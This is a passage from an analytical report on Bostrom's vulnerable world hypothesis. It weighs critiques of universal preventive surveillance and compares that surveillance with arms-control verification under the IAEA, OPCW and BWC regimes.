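Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. It would have to stay in power before it could prevent anything, so it would seek out and destroy dissent. He thinks at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resent and resist such a government, the same share whose deaths would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. In many of the deadliest events in history, states killed or starved their own people. Such a state also might not protect its subjects from dangerous weapons. In his reply to critics, Tabarrok says that it could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might create them to keep its position.

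The 15 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can resent a government without being killed by it, and a regime that can watch everybody may need to kill fewer people than one that rules by terror. Tabarrok's point about motives is stronger. Bostrom's argument requires a government that uses extraordinary power to prevent mass death, and Tabarrok sees no reason to expect that unless people first find new ways to constrain states.

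Ćirković worries about totalitarianism's effect on the apocalyptic residual, because it tends to radicalize people. He calls this tendency the "Ye Wenjie effect", after the character in *The Three-Body Problem*. He fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and makes the world more vulnerable.

In the previous section's example, a system that catches 99 per cent of the 8,000 attackers lets 80 through, and devastation becomes certain once 1,200 get through. Repression would therefore have to multiply the number who get through by fifteen to cancel the system's benefit completely. Doubling that number would raise the chance of devastation by about 8 percentage points. The effect is more serious where one successful attack is enough for catastrophe, because each new attacker then adds almost as much risk as the last. If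 repression also turns some freedom officers against the regime, the detection rate will fall too.

Brewer begins with the best case, a system that is global, extremely effective, democratically approved and run by good people. Even then, she expects it to discourage new or eccentric ideas, which often need privacy to develop. She also expects it to make trust less valuable, because people would no longer choose whom to trust. A system that seemed to work could also lead governments to neglect other defences. If the people in charge might be bad, would-be destroyers gain a new target in the surveillance administration, where they can seek jobs.

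One commenter answered that people adapt, and that losses of this kind are small compared with the danger of global catastrophe. Brewer largely agreed, and said her main worry was totalitarianism. She added that some of the harms appear only when surveillance is very widespread. If so, the success of modest surveillance is poor evidence that universal surveillance would be worth having.

### The trade-off as an inequality

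The following comparison is this report's own. Suppose that lasting tyranny and civilizational devastation are equally bad, and ignore every other cost and benefit. The system then helps only if

**v × r > t**

where *v* is the chance of devastation without the system, *r* is the share of that risk which the system removes, and *t* is the number of percentage points it adds to the risk of lasting tyranny, all over the same period. If *v* is 10 per cent and *r* is one half, *t* must stay below 5 percentage points.

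The previous section's example supplies some values for *r*, because in that example devastation was certain if nobody stopped any of the 8,000 attackers.

| Attackers caught | Share of risk removed (*r*) | Limit on added tyranny risk (*t*) if *v* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 5% | 0.5 points |
| 99% | about 30% | 3 points |
| 99.9% | about 56% | 5.6 points |

A system that caught nine attackers in ten would therefore be worth having only if it added almost nothing to the risk of tyranny. To halve the risk of devastation, it would have to catch about 99.8 per cent of them. If *v* is 10 per cent, even that benefit would be cancelled if the panopticon doubled Caplan's 5 per cent estimate of the risk of tyranny, although *v* might well be higher over the thousand years his estimate covers.

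Treating the two outcomes as equally bad probably favours the system. Civilization might recover from the death of 15 per cent of humanity within a few generations, while Caplan's tyranny lasts a thousand years or more. If the tyranny is twice as bad, each limit in the table halves.

Bostrom says that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, but his point about starting in a calm period implies that this added risk, *t*, could be negative. That is possible only under a strict condition. Let *k* be the chance that the carefully built system leads to tyranny, *c* the chance that one built in a crisis does, and *p* the chance that a crisis would otherwise produce such a system. If the careful system fully replaces the other, and nothing else changes the risk of tyranny, *t* equals *k* − *pc*, which is negative only when *k* is less than *pc*. The careful system has to be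 safer by a factor of more than 1/*p* because it will definitely be built, whereas the crisis system only might be. If *p* is one in four, the careful system must be less than a quarter as likely to lead to tyranny as the crisis system.

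## How it compares with arms-control verification

Preventive policing is meant to restrain individuals. To restrain states, Bostrom turns to a second remedy, strong global governance.

Freedom tags would do little to restrain a government, which could monitor all its citizens and still launch nuclear missiles. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" world, in which a nuclear power could destroy its rival's arsenal by attacking first, so each side has a reason to attack before the other does. His solution is a global authority that orders all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and sets up inspections as intrusive as necessary to stop anyone from rebuilding them. Alternatively, the authority could keep an arsenal in case a state cheated.

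Bostrom says very little about how domestic surveillance would affect arms treaties. It might make them easier to verify, but he thinks it equally plausible that it would make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He does not examine how existing treaties work, so the fuller comparison below is not his.

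### How inspectors keep track of plutonium

Parties to an arms-control treaty use inspections, monitoring and data exchanges to verify that the others comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-known verification system, called safeguards, to detect whether states are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons.

A state declares its nuclear material and gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the design of each facility that holds it. Operators record what enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare those records with the state's reports, count and measure items, and take samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record activity around it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to defeat these checks, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another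 plant during an inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates this conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months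 for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could therefore finish the weapon parts before the next one.

Accounting for declared material does not reveal a plant that a state never declared. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and this led to a 1997 model agreement that gave inspectors wider legal powers. Even with these powers, verification is manageable largely because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and hard to make. If a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery, the agency would have to account for ordinary materials in every home.

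### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a verification system, run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to a summary published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW assesses what states declare, inspects declared military and industrial sites, investigates alleged use, and conducts "challenge inspections" when a member state requests them.

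OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. States have asked for other kinds of mission instead. Governments have also been slow to prepare for inspectors. According to the same document, 51 of the 193 member states had not named the points of entry that inspection teams should use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies.

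The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no comparable verification system. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that an effective convention would need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but they think the convention is unlikely to be strengthened soon. A working group has been negotiating over how to strengthen it. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that 93.5 per cent of the group's draft was agreed or close to agreement after its August 2026 session. But the verification passages still under negotiation concerned what future discussions might cover, so even full agreement would not send inspectors into laboratories. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* lists the next session for 7–11 December 2026, after which the group's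 mandate expires. The treaty system is therefore weakest in biology, the field from which Bostrom draws his example of a single attack that kills billions.

### What a treaty can afford to miss

| | Treaty verification | High-tech panopticon |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | States and their facilities | Every person |
| What monitors look for | Mainly controlled materials, weapons and equipment | Suspicious behaviour, perhaps with everyday objects |
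| Tolerated error | Some misses, if cheating still doesn't pay | Almost none for the worst technologies |
| Consent and reciprocity | States join by treaty, though their duties are unequal | Wearers cannot refuse |
| What follows detection | Diplomacy, sanctions, occasionally force | Officers intervene before the act |

Arms-control verification can tolerate far more error than the panopticon could. The IAEA's glossary illustrates how intensive a check might be with an inspection of fresh fuel that has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a gross defect. If 8,000 people could each devastate civilization, the panopticon could tolerate a miss rate of only about one in 800,000.

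Treaties can rely on much less accurate checks because most governments have something to lose. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set this out in a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The agreement saves the two sides a total of *S* by sparing them an arms race or a war, and some of that saving can reward the first state for complying. Let *G* be what that state would gain from new weapons compared with being caught and punished, *k* the cost of the attempt, and δ the discount on the next period's payoffs. An agreement without inspectors is then possible only if

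**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k**

The left-hand side is the largest reward that the state could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. If λ is 10 per cent, *G* is five times *S*, and *k* is negligible, the watching state needs to detect only about 44 per cent of attempts in each period. With inspectors, the condition is similar except that τ is higher, but the agreement must also meet a second condition, about security.

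Coe and Vaynman write only about states, but the inequality shows why their logic fails for the apocalyptic residual. If no reward matters to a person, the left-hand side is zero even when detection is certain. Others can only make the attempt more costly or less likely to succeed. The freedom tag is meant to reduce the chance of success, so an alarm is useful only if the police arrive before the man at the kitchen table connects his battery. An IAEA inspector who finds plutonium missing, by contrast, only has to raise the alarm. The agency has no police force, but its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do.

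Syria shows how slow and uncertain that response can be, and that some governments are not deterred either. It joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and declared a programme that inspectors were thought to have eliminated by 2016. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that OPCW investigations later proved Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Member states suspended its voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), a research institute in Washington. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors working with the new authorities found dozens of undeclared munitions in May 2026, more than a year after the Assad regime fell. This was a terrible failure for the people the regime attacked, but the treaty remained in force and inspectors eventually had another chance, which nobody would have after the release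 of a pathogen that could kill billions.

### When proof of innocence is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman's main argument is about why states so seldom agree to limit arms, even though doing so would save them vast sums. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If proving compliance takes more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible.

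Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. By contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships between the world wars because spies could count the ships without anyone opening a base to inspectors.

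The conflict between proof and safety is worse when the banned item is small, resembles something innocent, or can be made quickly or in many places, and when inspectors would see other secrets at the same site. An easy nuclear bomb is close to the worst case in all these respects. Anybody could assemble one at home in minutes from household objects, and a camera that watched for it would also record the family's arguments, passwords and political meetings.

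Citizens under a panopticon would therefore face a problem similar to Iraq's. Someone who covers his camera to hide an affair or a meeting of dissidents looks just like one who covers it to build a bomb. But Iraq could keep inspectors out and accept the consequences, whereas the wearer of a freedom tag has no lawful way to refuse. Fear of exploitation can prevent an agreement between states, but it would not stop a government from surveilling its citizens, who would have to rely on safeguards such as structured transparency.

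Reciprocity would not protect ordinary citizens much either. Ministers would have to wear tags if everybody did, but citizens would have no right to watch the ministers' recordings. Treaties are not fully reciprocal either. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary offers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. But a state can negotiate before it joins a treaty and leave afterwards, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

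### Citizen reporting and secret warheads

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project to build the atomic bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, proposed "societal verification", in which citizens would monitor their governments. States that agreed to abolish nuclear weapons would pass laws giving every citizen the right and the duty to report violations to an international body.

Whistleblowing suits large weapons programmes, which need many workers. If each of 500 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the programme, the chance that at least one would report it would be 99 per cent. With a team of five, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and someone working alone has no colleague to report them. The employees' choices would not be fully independent, because patriotism or fear could keep all of them silent. Israel imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu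 for 18 years after he revealed details of its nuclear programme in 1986. Bostrom includes better whistleblower systems among his partial measures, and they would be most useful against a laboratory or an organised group.

Zero-knowledge warhead verification is meant to let inspectors confirm that a warhead awaiting dismantlement is genuine without seeing its design, which the owner must keep secret. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed sending neutrons through the warhead towards a bank of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with a count equal to a fixed total minus what a genuine warhead should add. A fake produces uneven totals, while a genuine warhead brings every detector to about the same total, so the result reveals nothing about its design.

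The owner might try to load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To guard against this, inspectors also test a reference warhead that they already trust, and choose at random which set of detectors to use with which object. An owner who cheats would escape detection about half the time in one round, but only about 3 per cent of the time over five rounds.

A similar method might let people prove specific facts about themselves without exposing everything else. But the warhead method works because inspectors can compare the object with a genuine warhead, and there is no such reference for an attack that uses a technology nobody has invented yet.

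### States that refuse

Some dangers would require both of Bostrom's remedies, preventive policing and global governance. If anyone could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, an attacker in one poorly policed country could threaten people in all the others. Bostrom therefore writes that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack continuous surveillance or some equally reliable means of prevention. In his view, a state that refused because it valued freedom too highly, or because its constitution protected privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it were otherwise governed admirably. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

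Comparing a state that refuses surveillance to a failed state is reasonable as far as the danger to other countries goes. The state's obligation to adopt surveillance is weaker for a weapon that destroys one city, because the state would suffer much of the damage itself, and an attacker who crossed the border would come under the neighbour's surveillance. But a failed state cannot control its territory, whereas a refusing state may have decided democratically that surveillance is worse than the danger.

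Universal participation would be very hard to achieve. If each of 193 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of running the system properly, the chance that all of them did would be only about 14 per cent. Verifying their compliance would also raise the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because foreign inspectors with access to a country's recordings could watch its soldiers, weapons scientists and cabinet. If the government exempted those people, the system would not monitor some of the people best able to make a biological weapon.

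Bostrom's answer to reluctant states is stronger global governance. He adds that one superpower could in theory address the dangers in his vulnerable world hypothesis if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He acknowledges that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) mainly discuss the scholar Nathan Sears's proposal to treat humanity's survival as a security goal, as governments treat national survival. They reply that somebody has to decide what counts as humanity's interest and which emergency measures it justifies, and that the decision would probably fall to states that are already powerful. They worry that "existential security" could then become the work of a "global security elite" that presents its own interests as everyone's.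 They cite Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign of where uncritical thinking about security may lead.

Ćirković cites Hobson and Corry's article as an example of how people misunderstand Bostrom. He is right that they treat a conditional argument too much like a proposal. But he defends the measures as proportionate to the threat, which assumes that somebody can assess the threat fairly, and Hobson and Corry's objection is about who would assess it. Under Bostrom's superpower scenario, the same state could declare the emergency and impose the surveillance.
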